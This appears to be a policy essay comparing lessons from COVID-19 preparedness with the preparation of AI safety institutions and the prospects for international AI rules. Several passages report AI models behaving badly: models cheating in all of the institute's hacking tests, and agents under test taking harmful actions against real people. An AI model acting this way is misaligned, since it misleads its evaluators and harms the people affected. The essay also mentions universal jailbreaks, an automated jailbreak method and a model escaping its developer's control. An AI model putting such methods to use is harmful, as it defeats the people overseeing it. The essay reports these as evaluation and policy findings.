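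AI institutions are *likely* to repeat this failure. Their tests cover more than one threat, so they are less exposed than Britain was in 2020, and CISA's playbook shows that an exercise can produce results. But their preparations are weakest for loss of control and for dangers that nobody tests for, and in Britain no one yet has the job of closing those gaps. No AI emergency has yet tested these plans, so there is no record of them failing.

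## What did preparedness get right?

While British officials planned for influenza, a few vaccine researchers spent years studying coronaviruses. On 8 December 2020 a hospital in Coventry gave the first dose of a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial, 332 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

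### Research that began before the outbreak

Coronaviruses enter human cells using a surface protein called the spike, which changes shape in the process. Antibodies against the earlier shape block infection best, but a spike made without the rest of the virus tends to flip into the later one. Barney Graham of the US National Institutes of Health, the structural biologist Jason McLellan and their colleagues had solved a similar problem in 2013 for RSV, a common lung infection. In 2017 their team reported that replacing two amino acids in the MERS coronavirus's spike with proline, a stiff one, locked the protein in its earlier shape. Mice given the locked version made more antibodies able to stop the virus.

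Pfizer and BioNTech, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax all used this change in their COVID-19 vaccines. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine did not use it and still worked, though less well in its trials, so the change was helpful but not essential.

The second line of research concerned messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine gets the recipient's cells to make a piece of the virus, so a manufacturer can adapt it to a new virus by changing the instructions. Early versions caused too much inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of the RNA's building blocks prevented much of this inflammation, and other researchers later found fatty particles that could carry the RNA into cells.

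Moderna and the National Institutes of Health were already working together on a MERS vaccine when the new virus appeared. They finalized the design of their COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after the genome came out, and gave it to the first volunteer on 16 March.

In a 2023 *BMJ* paper, Hussain Lalani and colleagues found that the US government had spent at least $31.9 billion on mRNA vaccines, only $337 million of it before the pandemic. About two-thirds of that earlier money came from the Defense Department and BARDA, the federal agency that develops drugs and vaccines for emergencies. The rest was ordinary science funding, and nobody had paid for the RSV work in order to prepare for a coronavirus. So preparedness programmes and general research funding both deserve some of the credit.

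Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi, at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas, had made a SARS vaccine by 2016 but could not find money to test it in people because SARS had disappeared. Hotez told Congress in March 2020 that the vaccine might have offered some protection against the new virus. Nobody can check this, but a finished human trial would at least have told researchers more about the safety of coronavirus vaccines.

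### What CEPI's early money bought

CEPI, the vaccine coalition founded in 2017, started with $460 million. In 2018 it agreed to support Oxford's MERS vaccine, which used the same harmless carrier virus as Oxford's later COVID-19 vaccine.

On 23 January 2020, while WHO's committee was still divided over whether to declare an emergency, CEPI announced funding for three COVID-19 vaccines. It offered Inovio up to $9 million and Moderna about $1 million, and also backed the University of Queensland. CEPI did not have to wait for a declaration, and if the vaccines had not been needed, it would have lost only the grant money.

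Only Moderna's vaccine succeeded. Queensland stopped work in December 2020 because its vaccine made recipients test falsely positive for HIV, and Inovio's never came into general use. But a funder should expect most vaccines to fail, and can still succeed by backing several. If each has a chance p of working, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of n vaccines works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

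If each candidate vaccine independently has a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of seven works is 79 per cent. The real chance for COVID-19 was probably lower, because most of the leading vaccines targeted the same spike protein and could have failed together. HIV still has no vaccine after four decades and many attempts. COVID-19 researchers were lucky that the new virus belonged to a family they had studied and that its spike was a good target.

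### Emergency money and its limits

Most of the vaccine money came after the virus had spread. CEPI then promised up to $388 million to Novavax and up to $384 million for the Oxford vaccine. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to build factories and make doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. In July the government agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. In August it agreed to buy another 100 million from Moderna for about $1.5 billion. According to Lalani, 92 per cent of US government spending on mRNA vaccines after the pandemic began went on purchases.

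This money sped up development by letting companies run its stages at the same time instead of one after another. The pandemic also shortened the trials because the disease was widespread. Pfizer enrolled about 43,000 people and gave half of them the vaccine. It had its result after 170 had fallen ill, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8 ÷ 162, or 95 per cent. Reaching 170 cases of a rare disease could have taken years.

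Estimates of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented differ widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million when the researchers counted excess deaths. John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated about 2.5 million for 2020 to 2024, partly because they assumed that an infected person was less likely to die. Even the lower estimate equals more than a third of the COVID-19 deaths that governments reported.

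Vaccines went first to countries that could pay. Anthony So and Joshua Woo found that by mid-November 2020 high-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's population, had reserved just over half of the doses sold in advance. CEPI, WHO and the vaccine alliance Gavi had set up COVAX that year to share vaccines more fairly. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion. It had relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India held back exports in March 2021 when its own epidemic surged. At the end of 2021 about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

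Watson's team estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if each had met COVAX's target of vaccinating 20 per cent of its people. CEPI could do little about the shortfall because its $1 million gave it little influence over Moderna, which did not agree to supply COVAX until May 2021. The preparation had covered how to make a vaccine quickly but not how to share it, and who got it then depended on rich governments' emergency money.

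### Places that had fought SARS or MERS

The other apparent success was in places that had recently dealt with a dangerous coronavirus. Taiwan set up a national command centre in 2004, after SARS, and changed its disease control law so that the centre could direct several ministries. Officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day WHO first learned of the outbreak, and activated the command centre on 20 January. Jason Wang, Chun Ng and Robert Brook, writing in the medical journal *JAMA*, counted at least 124 measures that Taiwan took over the next five weeks. For example, officials linked the health insurance database to travel records in one day, so that doctors could see where a patient had been.

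After struggling to test people quickly during its 2015 MERS outbreak, South Korea created an emergency procedure for approving tests and gave health officials the power to trace contacts through phone, bank card and camera records. On 27 January 2020, with only four known COVID-19 cases, officials asked roughly 20 companies to develop a test. They approved the first kit on 4 February and had tested more than 250,000 people by mid-March.

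| Place | Earlier outbreak | What it built afterwards | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million, end of 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | SARS, 2003 | Command centre, stronger disease law | 0.3 |
| Vietnam | SARS, 2003 | 2007 disease law, emergency operations centre | 0.4 |
| Singapore | SARS, 2003 | 330-bed infectious disease hospital | 5 |
| South Korea | MERS, 2015 | Emergency test approval, tracing powers | 18 |
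| Canada | SARS, 2003 | Public Health Agency of Canada | about 410 |

Canada's record gives reason to doubt that experience with an outbreak is enough to keep a country prepared. SARS killed 44 people there in 2003, the most outside Asia, and the government founded a national public health agency the next year. But *The Globe and Mail* reported that Canada's early warning network for outbreaks had stopped issuing alerts in 2019. Singapore, which had also experienced SARS, traced its early COVID-19 cases well but overlooked the crowded dormitories of its migrant workers, where most of its infections in 2020 occurred.

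Geography may explain some of the success credited to experience with SARS, but being easy to seal off probably helped only the governments that chose to act early. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed. Australia and New Zealand also kept deaths very low with almost no experience of SARS. But Britain and Ireland are islands too, and Vietnam has a long land border with China.

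Another theory is that East Asians had some immunity from earlier exposure to related viruses. Researchers found immune cells that recognised the new virus in people who had never caught it, but they found them in Europe and America too. Hong Kong's experience is strong evidence against the theory. It had few deaths until early 2022, when the omicron variant reached older residents, most of whom had not accepted vaccination. More than 9,000 of the city's 7.4 million people died within a few months.

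Hong Ru, Endong Yang and Kunru Zou found in 2021 that in countries where people had died of SARS, the public looked for information about COVID-19 earlier and governments responded sooner. This is better evidence that experience with SARS sped up the response than that it reduced deaths. Few countries had SARS deaths, and most of them were in one region, so a statistical study cannot easily separate the effect of that experience from everything else they share.

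### What held up

Standing capacity also worked well in Britain, despite the faults in the country's plans. The RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments on patients in ordinary hospitals, started in March 2020 and used research staff the health service already employed. By 16 June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators.

An agency can have laboratories and trained staff and still fail. The CDC sent out its own COVID-19 test in early February 2020, and a faulty component gave many state laboratories unusable results. American regulators did not let other laboratories use their own tests until 29 February. South Korea had comparable scientists, but it had several test suppliers and a procedure it had designed after its last failure.

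The evidence therefore favours technical capacity and practised agencies over scores, which did not reliably predict outcomes, and declarations, which did not make most governments act. But capacity helped most where officials had recently used it against a similar threat and where a failure in one part of the system could not stop the rest.

### An AI taskforce on the vaccine model

In April 2020 the British government set up a Vaccine Taskforce and soon appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, to lead it and report directly to the prime minister. By December the taskforce had contracts for 267 million doses of five vaccines, according to the National Audit Office. The government's press release of 24 April 2023, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, describes the AI taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute as "modelled on the success" of the vaccine one.

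The Vaccine Taskforce was indeed a model for the UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce, but safety was not the main purpose at first. In April the main aims were to build national capability and spread the use of AI, and the money was for computing infrastructure and public services. Safety research had become prominent by 18 June, when ministers appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised him the Vaccine Taskforce's "agility and delegated authority" and a direct line to the prime minister.

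Britain's AI taskforce also moved quickly. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, reports that within 81 days the taskforce had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies. The EU's AI Office had no head of its safety unit after 104 days. CFG attributes the British approach partly to lessons from COVID-19. These figures measure hiring, not results, but an institute needs skilled staff to test models.

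Two other parts of the vaccine model were missing for AI. Bingham had billions of pounds to offer companies that wanted to sell, and she got contracts in return. AI developers did not need Hogarth's £100 million, and they promised him early or priority access to their models, a promise that proved fragile in September 2026. The second missing part was a proven product to buy. A trial can show that a vaccine works, but *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

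### What the institute has delivered

Specialists in AI expect to start a job about a week after applying, but the civil service must normally hold an open competition. In 2024 the institute asked the civil service's regulator, the Civil Service Commission, for another way to hire. The Commission approved exceptions in groups, for defined kinds of role, on condition that candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews (*Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, 2026). It monitored the results, raised the number of exceptions and has since offered the method to other public bodies.

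The institute had more than 30 researchers in May 2024 and over 100 technical staff by July 2026, when its parent ministry published its annual report (DSIT, 2026). The weakness is that the commission treats such exceptions as a way to get scarce skills for a fixed period. The institute also changed both its director and its chief scientist between the end of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. South Korea and Taiwan benefited from officials who remembered the last outbreak, and a body with short contracts and well-paid alternatives nearby may struggle to keep people with that kind of experience.

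The institute has a substantial testing record. Beaumont (2025), then its director, reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its attempts to get past the biological safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic exposed dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any request. The institute and Gray Swan also tested AI agents and found 62,000 vulnerabilities. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that developers had fixed "a large number" of flaws before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

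These are repairs to real products, which is more than any pandemic ranking could show. But the figures come from the institute and its own minister, and a count of flaws found does not show how many remain. In February 2026 the institute, which publishes as AISI, reported an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so developers' repairs had evidently not stopped that kind of attack. In July it also found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, which makes the scores harder to trust. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that the institute's own safeguards also failed that month, when AI agents under test took harmful actions against real people and organisations.

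Its most durable product may be software. In 2024 the institute released Inspect, a free toolkit for building and scoring tests of AI models. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests, and more than 240 people have contributed to the main code, according to AISI. METR built its own testing platform on Inspect. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research, which also tests AI systems, explains that after a three-month trial it retired a framework it had used for tens of thousands of test samples. Several other governments use Inspect. In June 2026 the institute added a guide to the equipment and methods behind its tests, so that a new institute would not have to start from nothing.

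Like the mRNA and spike research, Inspect is useful whatever the next threat is, and no company or foreign government can take it back. The same is true of the institute's work on models with downloadable weights, which it can test without permission. In July 2026 it found that the best of these models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than for most of 2025. It also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, jointly with its American counterpart. Work of this kind could continue during an interruption like the one in September.

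Research on remedies is much smaller. By February 2026 the Alignment Project had £27 million for its first 60 projects, compared with the $460 million CEPI began with. Like a vaccine portfolio, it backs many projects at once, but this approach depends on the funder being able to recognise a success. In October the institute found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models worked as a safeguard, though someone who trained the model further might undo it. Trials of AI in cyber defence have gone further. The Cabinet Office says two government pilots helped to identify and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in public computer systems.

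### A laboratory that depends on its suppliers

On 24 October 2026 the government announced a laboratory that will use AI against biological threats. Its first two tasks are to detect new threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and will work with the public health, animal health and defence laboratories. The medicines regulator will help it prepare for emergencies and for drugs that AI has designed.

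The lab's aim fits what worked in 2020. The lab would be standing technical capacity, useful against natural outbreaks as well as attacks, and a faster start on a vaccine helps most in the first weeks. It would do less to shorten the stages that took longest. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days even without today's models. AI can suggest a design, but people still have to run trials and build factories.

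OpenAI and Anthropic have promised their share of the funding, up to £200 million, in kind rather than cash. Both will give credits for using their models. OpenAI will add computing power and access to its most capable relevant systems, and Anthropic will add access and technical support. Each company sets the price of its own product, so the credits may cost them much less than the headline sum. Stan (2026) notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government named no director, site or start date and gave no period for its own £100 million. Earlier in October, Nvidia had pledged $250 million to British AI safety research, also in computing power.

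The companies' pledges are useful because a lab that wants to design vaccines with the best AI systems has to get them from the companies that make them, and it could afford far less at market prices. The conflict of interest is also milder than it would be at the AI Security Institute, since the lab's main job is to fight disease rather than to judge its donors' models. But its remit includes biological risks that AI makes possible. If its scientists found that a donor's model had made a dangerous step easier, they would have to report this about a company their daily work depended on.

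Access is the greater weakness. The lab will depend on "trusted access" to some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's most sensitive systems. Washington interrupted British testing of the two companies' models in September and could object again. The News International's *World's first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics* (2026) reports that Ben Spencer, the opposition's spokesman on AI, asked whether Britain might lose access to American technology by following EU rules. So far the threat to access has come from Washington's security policy, not from European rules.

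Having several suppliers reduces the risk. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and may provide its models, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will share its biological models. But three of the four are American companies or belong to one, so a single request from the White House could affect most of them at once, much as India's export decision affected COVAX. The lab could keep a fallback by making sure its essential tools also run on models it can download and store.

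What the companies have signed also matters. In 2020 the EU bought vaccines from AstraZeneca under a contract that required only "best reasonable efforts" to deliver. When production fell short, the EU received about 30 million doses in the first quarter of 2021 instead of 120 million. Because it had a contract, the EU could sue, and a Brussels judge ordered further deliveries that June. When the Cabinet Office announced the AI companies' pledges, it did not describe any notice period or say what would happen if a company withdrew during an outbreak.

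## Did COVID-19 itself produce lasting reform?

Britain's new laboratory is a small step against a danger that has not yet caused a disaster. Many people who work on AI risk expect governments to do much more after a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger is real. COVID-19 killed far more people than most imagined warning shots would, and governments have had almost seven years to respond.

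### Advice after H1N1 and Ebola

Earlier outbreaks were warnings too. Expert reviews made recommendations after H1N1 and Ebola, but governments fully carried out only a minor part of them, according to *Building on the Past* (2021), a study by staff of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. This is a little unfair to governments, because about half of the recommendations were as vague as "strengthening WHO", so nobody could tell whether anyone had followed them. About a third of the review bodies had published only since 2019 or had not finished their work.

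Some earlier proposals were scaled back or had not been adopted when COVID-19 began. In 2016, a UN panel led by Jakaya Kikwete, a former president of Tanzania, asked for a high-level council on health crises under the General Assembly. A task force then proposed a temporary monitoring body instead, which led to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board. Another panel asked in 2015 for an intermediate level of alert. WHO still lacked that option in January 2020, when its divided committee wanted it.

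The panel's staff found that the recommendations governments adopted, such as founding CEPI and setting up a new emergencies programme at WHO, had four things in common: momentum from a crisis, political attention, available money, and no need for a long negotiation. Momentum and attention cannot explain much, because the neglected proposals came out of the same crises. The difference seems to be that governments could adopt the successful ones by funding them, without reopening the International Health Regulations (IHR).

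SARS is less of an exception than it looks, because it sped up a negotiation that was already under way. WHO's member states had asked for a revision of the regulations in 1995, eight years before the outbreak, and they agreed on a much broader set of binding regulations within two years of it.

### Rules written since 2020

The Independent Panel proposed its reforms as one package because it wanted governments to stop choosing only the easy ones, as its members explain in *Resetting international systems for pandemic preparedness and response*. Governments instead held two sets of negotiations in Geneva, one to amend the existing regulations and one to write a new agreement.

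The United States began the amendment process with its own proposals in January 2022, and member states adopted a final text on 1 June 2024. Its best-known addition is the "pandemic emergency", the new highest level of alert. The director-general can declare one if a disease that already counts as an international emergency meets further conditions. According to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025), the disease must have spread widely across several countries, overwhelmed their health systems and seriously disrupted society or trade, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also need a coordinated response from whole governments.

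The new level removes one source of confusion from February 2020, when many officials did not realise that WHO had already issued its highest alert. It does not oblige officials to act, because WHO's recommendations are still advice. Think Global Health explains that the amendments also create a committee of member states to support compliance and require each country to name a national authority responsible for the regulations. The committee can advise a government that breaks the rules but cannot punish it. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* calls the outcome historic and mentions a new mechanism for coordinating funding to build countries' capacities.

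Amendments to the regulations bind every member state that does not object in time. Governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject these amendments, which took effect for everyone else two months later (South Centre, 2025). The US government sent its rejection on 18 July, according to a Reuters report in ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules* (2025). A few other countries also refused, mostly on grounds of national sovereignty. South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, considers this objection misguided.

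By then the United States was leaving WHO. President Trump first tried to withdraw in July 2020, but President Biden reversed the decision on his first day in office. Trump ordered a new withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The first reason he gave in the order was WHO's handling of COVID-19. The pandemic therefore helped produce new international rules, but it also contributed to the withdrawal of the United States, which had proposed amending the old ones.

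### An agreement that nobody can sign

Member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. Its most concrete promise addresses the unequal supply of COVID-19 vaccines. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produced them, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at affordable prices.

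In return, manufacturers would get quick access to samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. Negotiators could not agree on the terms of this exchange, so they left the terms to an annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished. The annex was due in May 2026. BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026) reports that a seventh round of talks ended without a breakthrough that July.

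The dispute is over the terms on which countries share pathogen samples and data. African governments want access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits to be on an equal footing, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). Under their "federated model", samples and data would stay with the country or region that found them, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them. One argument against strict conditions is that companies can often get a pathogen's sequence anyway. Pakistan's delegate replied that countries will share quickly only if they can see what they get back.

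Delegates described a calm session in September with some convergence, although they were still discussing which pathogens the PABS annex should cover (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November, Tedros told the negotiators that they did not need a perfect system for all time. Governments now aim to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

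Sixty countries would then have to ratify the agreement. WHO's tobacco treaty needed 40 ratifications and entered into force 21 months after its adoption. At that pace the Pandemic Agreement would enter into force in early 2029, nine years after the start of the emergency that prompted it.

### Were the next outbreaks handled differently?

WHO declared an emergency over mpox in August 2024, and the first vaccine doses reached the Democratic Republic of Congo about three weeks later, which was quick by the standards of COVID-19. But wealthy countries had been using the same vaccine against mpox since 2022, while Congo had none, even though the disease had circulated there for decades.

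The Ebola epidemic of 2026 is a harder test. On 17 May, Tedros declared an emergency over an outbreak in Congo and Uganda before convening an Emergency Committee. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he noted that no director-general had done this before. The declaration came within days of the outbreak becoming known, compared with almost a year in Congo's previous large Ebola epidemic. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) says that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, the new level of alert.

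It is unclear how much the amendments contributed to this speed. The older regulations arguably already let the director-general decide first if the affected governments agreed, and Tedros had consulted both health ministers. He may have acted faster because he had become less willing to wait.

The faster alarm did not stop the epidemic. *Ebola stretches weakened global aid system* (Hiebert, 2026) reports that WHO thought the virus had probably spread for two months before anyone detected it. By mid-August, Congo had 5,021 confirmed cases and 2,378 deaths, and Tedros said the response was "still playing catch-up", according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026). By 17 November, the totals had passed 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026), about half the official death toll of the West African epidemic.

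Uganda did much better. When the Emergency Committee praised its response in WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), it had detected no new cases since 16 July. It had far fewer cases to trace and no war in the affected area, but it had also fought Ebola several times before, which fits the pattern of countries that did well against COVID-19 after experience with SARS or MERS.

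There was no approved vaccine for the Bundibugyo species of Ebola, which scientists had identified in 2007. *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years* (Jimenez and Nsofor, 2026) blames a lack of investment, even though CEPI had existed since 2017 to fill that gap. After COVID-19, the G7 countries had backed a "100 Days Mission" to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of an emergency. *Day Zero* (IPPS, 2026) counts from 17 May, which made the deadline 25 August. Two vaccines had entered human trials by then, but neither was approved. In mid-November, after 180 days, *Trump Gutted USAID. Congo Pays the Price in an Ebola Epidemic* (Gambino and Nabunya, 2026) still listed the lack of an effective vaccine among the main obstacles.

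They also blame conflict, poor health care and cuts to foreign aid. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), however, found that American money had arrived at least as fast as in earlier outbreaks. But the government had abolished USAID, which used to organise much of the work on the ground, and KFF could not yet tell what difference that made. Both accounts can be true, because money helps less without the people who knew how to spend it.

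### Three crises compared

Other crises have changed international rules faster than COVID-19 did. Wilkinson and colleagues compared the pandemic with the 2007–08 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack to learn what would have to be in place for an AI crisis to produce lasting rules. Chatham House published the comparison in March 2026.

In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers and understood how one failing bank could bring down others. Governments made the G20 their main forum for economic policy, replaced a weak coordinating body with the Financial Stability Board, and agreed on the Basel III standards, under which banks hold more capital. Regulators also score the largest banks on how much the financial system depends on them, and a score above a threshold automatically brings closer supervision and a higher capital requirement.

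WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Security specialists in companies and government dealt with it largely through informal contacts, and a researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to follow up.

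Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the response to the financial crisis worked because it met four conditions at once:

- The harm was symmetric, meaning that it hit all the major powers in similar ways.
- Capable institutions already existed.
- Experts and governments agreed on the basic facts.
- Someone had enough authority to act quickly.

They judge that COVID-19 failed these tests despite its scale. Governments argued over the virus's origin, treated expert advice as political, and could blame China or one another instead of admitting a shared weakness. Rich countries bought up vaccines. WHO was already weakened and could not enforce anything, so it could not take charge.

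The argument is plausible, but three crises are too few to prove it. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and three cases can cover at most three of them. If the financial crisis met every condition and COVID-19 met none, comparing them cannot show which condition mattered, or whether the cause was something else.

The ratings are also debatable. China's economy grew by about 9 per cent in 2009 while the American and European economies shrank, so the harm was far from symmetric. The commission that Congress set up to explain the crisis produced three competing accounts. COVID-19 reached every major power, and scientists agreed within weeks on which virus caused it. Someone who rated the crises without knowing what followed might have scored them closer together.

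The contrast in outcomes is also less clear-cut. Chatham House considers that COVID-19 produced little or no durable international architecture, but the amended International Health Regulations now legally bind most countries. Basel III, the success in the comparison, is a voluntary standard that governments write into their own laws, and Britain and the United States have both delayed its final part. The amendments are real reform in the sense that they are legally binding, and defenders of the post-COVID reforms can also point to the Pandemic Fund and WHO's higher membership fees.

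The Independent Panel's co-chairs, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, had wanted COVID-19 to be the last pandemic of its kind, but they wrote in *No time to gamble* (2024) that at the current rate of change it would not be. The 2026 Ebola epidemic supports them on the most important question, since the new rules did not bring a faster vaccine or an early end to the outbreak. Governments changed how WHO raises an alarm but did not settle who would provide what to whom.

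The delay would matter even more for AI. The amendments took effect more than five and a half years after the emergency of January 2020. At the same pace, AI rules taking effect now would be a response to an accident in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT.

### Drafting the agreement first

The condition with the most support outside these three cases is that institutions, and preferably a draft, exist before the crisis. SARS fits, as does the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. In 1984 and 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and helping other countries. Within five months of the explosion, governments adopted two binding conventions on the same subjects.

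Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft AI treaties now, for use when a crisis makes them politically possible. The drafts would be modular and include "red lines" that define unacceptable risks. Governments would also prepare ways to shut down a dangerous model and set up direct lines between capitals, like the Cold War "red phones". In their account, neither great power will agree to much today, because the US sees no reason to restrain its industry through a treaty and China cannot accept outside inspection of confidential model weights.

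The Pandemic Agreement shows how a modular treaty can stall. Its negotiators moved the hardest question into an annex but made the whole agreement wait for it, so countries still could not sign it 18 months after its adoption. The amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect in less than 16 months because countries that did not object were bound by them. An AI treaty could let each module take effect on its own and allow updates to technical limits without new ratifications. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer already allows such updates, and its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it covers.

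A draft cannot settle a conflict of interest, though. Governments knew from earlier influenza outbreaks that poor countries wanted something in return for their samples, and they still did not agree on the terms after COVID-19 killed millions. Who writes the draft also matters. Chatham House says that after the 2008 financial crisis the advanced economies wrote most of the new rules, and countries that had suffered from the crisis had little say. A ready-made AI treaty from the few countries with leading AI companies would invite the same complaint that has held up the pathogen annex.

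The Manchester Compact, a set of common principles that Britain wants countries to agree on during its G20 presidency in 2027, is the closest thing to a draft so far. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both the US and China and became important by responding to a crisis. But its agreements are not binding, and principles alone would give officials little to use in an emergency. The compact would be more useful if it also defined a reportable incident, named the official in each country who receives the report, and committed leaders to meet within a set number of days. Governments would probably find those terms easier to accept than limits on their companies.

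### Which AI incidents would bring reform?

The four conditions give a rough way to compare possible incidents. Ratings on these conditions are judgements, and a government could improve some of them by preparing.

| Incident | Harm shared by major powers? | Institution in place? | Agreed facts? | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI failure freezes banks or payments in several large economies | Yes | Central banks, Financial Stability Board | Probably | International rules, mainly for finance |
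| AI agents disable hospitals or a power grid in one country | No | National cyber agencies | Partly, since tracing an attacker is slow | National rules |
| Terrorists use AI to help make a pathogen | Yes, if it spreads | WHO, but no inspectors for biological weapons | Doubtful, since AI's contribution would be hard to prove | Narrow measures, such as checks on DNA orders |
| A model escapes its developer's control | Unclear | None with this task | Doubtful, since the developer holds the evidence | Rules in the developer's own country, if any |
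| AI gradually displaces workers or manipulates the public | Uneven | Many, with none in charge | No | Little |

Authority to act follows much the same order. Central banks can intervene within hours, and national cyber agencies can coordinate a response within their own countries, but no official could order several countries to shut down an escaped model.

Small AI incidents have already had some effect. After security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing, Britain gave its AI institute more money and the US government told developers to report such incidents. Governments took similar steps after Ebola because each could act alone, without negotiating a treaty.

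International reform would therefore be most likely after an incident that stopped payments or basic services in several major economies and had a cause engineers could demonstrate. It would be among the least likely after a loss of control, although that is one of the dangers AI safety institutes were founded to study. Governments could make reform after a loss of control more likely by agreeing beforehand on independent investigators with a right to the developer's records, because a company's account of its own accident would be as easy to dispute as China's account of Wuhan.

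Even if a warning shot leads to reform, the reform might protect against the wrong threat. After the 2001 anthrax letters, American officials stockpiled supplies against bioterrorism, and the country ran short of masks in 2020. A banking failure caused by AI would probably lead to safer banks. Whether it also led to controls on more dangerous models would depend on whether someone had already connected such failures to the risks from those models and had a proposal ready.

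## How far do lessons from pandemics carry over to AI?

A warning shot can prompt reform only if AI becomes dangerous gradually enough for one to occur. Many people find the prospect of a gradual arrival reassuring because governments would have time to notice and correct problems. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, used the pandemic to question this reasoning in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020).

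She took her definition of a "slow takeoff" from Paul Christiano, who later became the American institute's first head of safety. Under this definition, world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even that would be very fast, because doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, while the world economy normally grows by about 3 per cent and takes some 23 years to double.

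If advanced AI arrives gradually, governments could learn from weaker systems, act on early warnings and agree in time that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that COVID-19 had offered the same chances and that most institutions had missed them. They did not adapt the lessons of SARS to a virus that people spread before they felt ill. Western governments had at least a month's warning and did not use it to buy protective equipment. As late as March 2020, many people called the disease overblown, and those who wanted to act early risked looking panicky next to sceptics, who seemed prudent. She concluded that unless institutions improved first, a gradual arrival of advanced AI might be little safer than a sudden one.

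### Are the problems familiar or new?

The main reply came from Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on making AI systems do what people intend. He expected fewer surprises from AI than from the pandemic, at least by the time it mattered most. COVID-19 had brought problems with no recent precedent, such as a worldwide breakdown in supplies. An AI system that pursues the wrong goal, however, probably does so for the same underlying reasons whether it is weak or powerful, so researchers could find the cause early, even though the damage would grow with the system's power.

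Shah also thought governments would have more time to act on AI. They had taken about two months to act against the virus, which was too slow, but with AI they would probably have years. Developers can also decide not to release a dangerous system, while nobody can stop every new virus from emerging. But he thought there might never be a moment of crisis that forced governments to decide.

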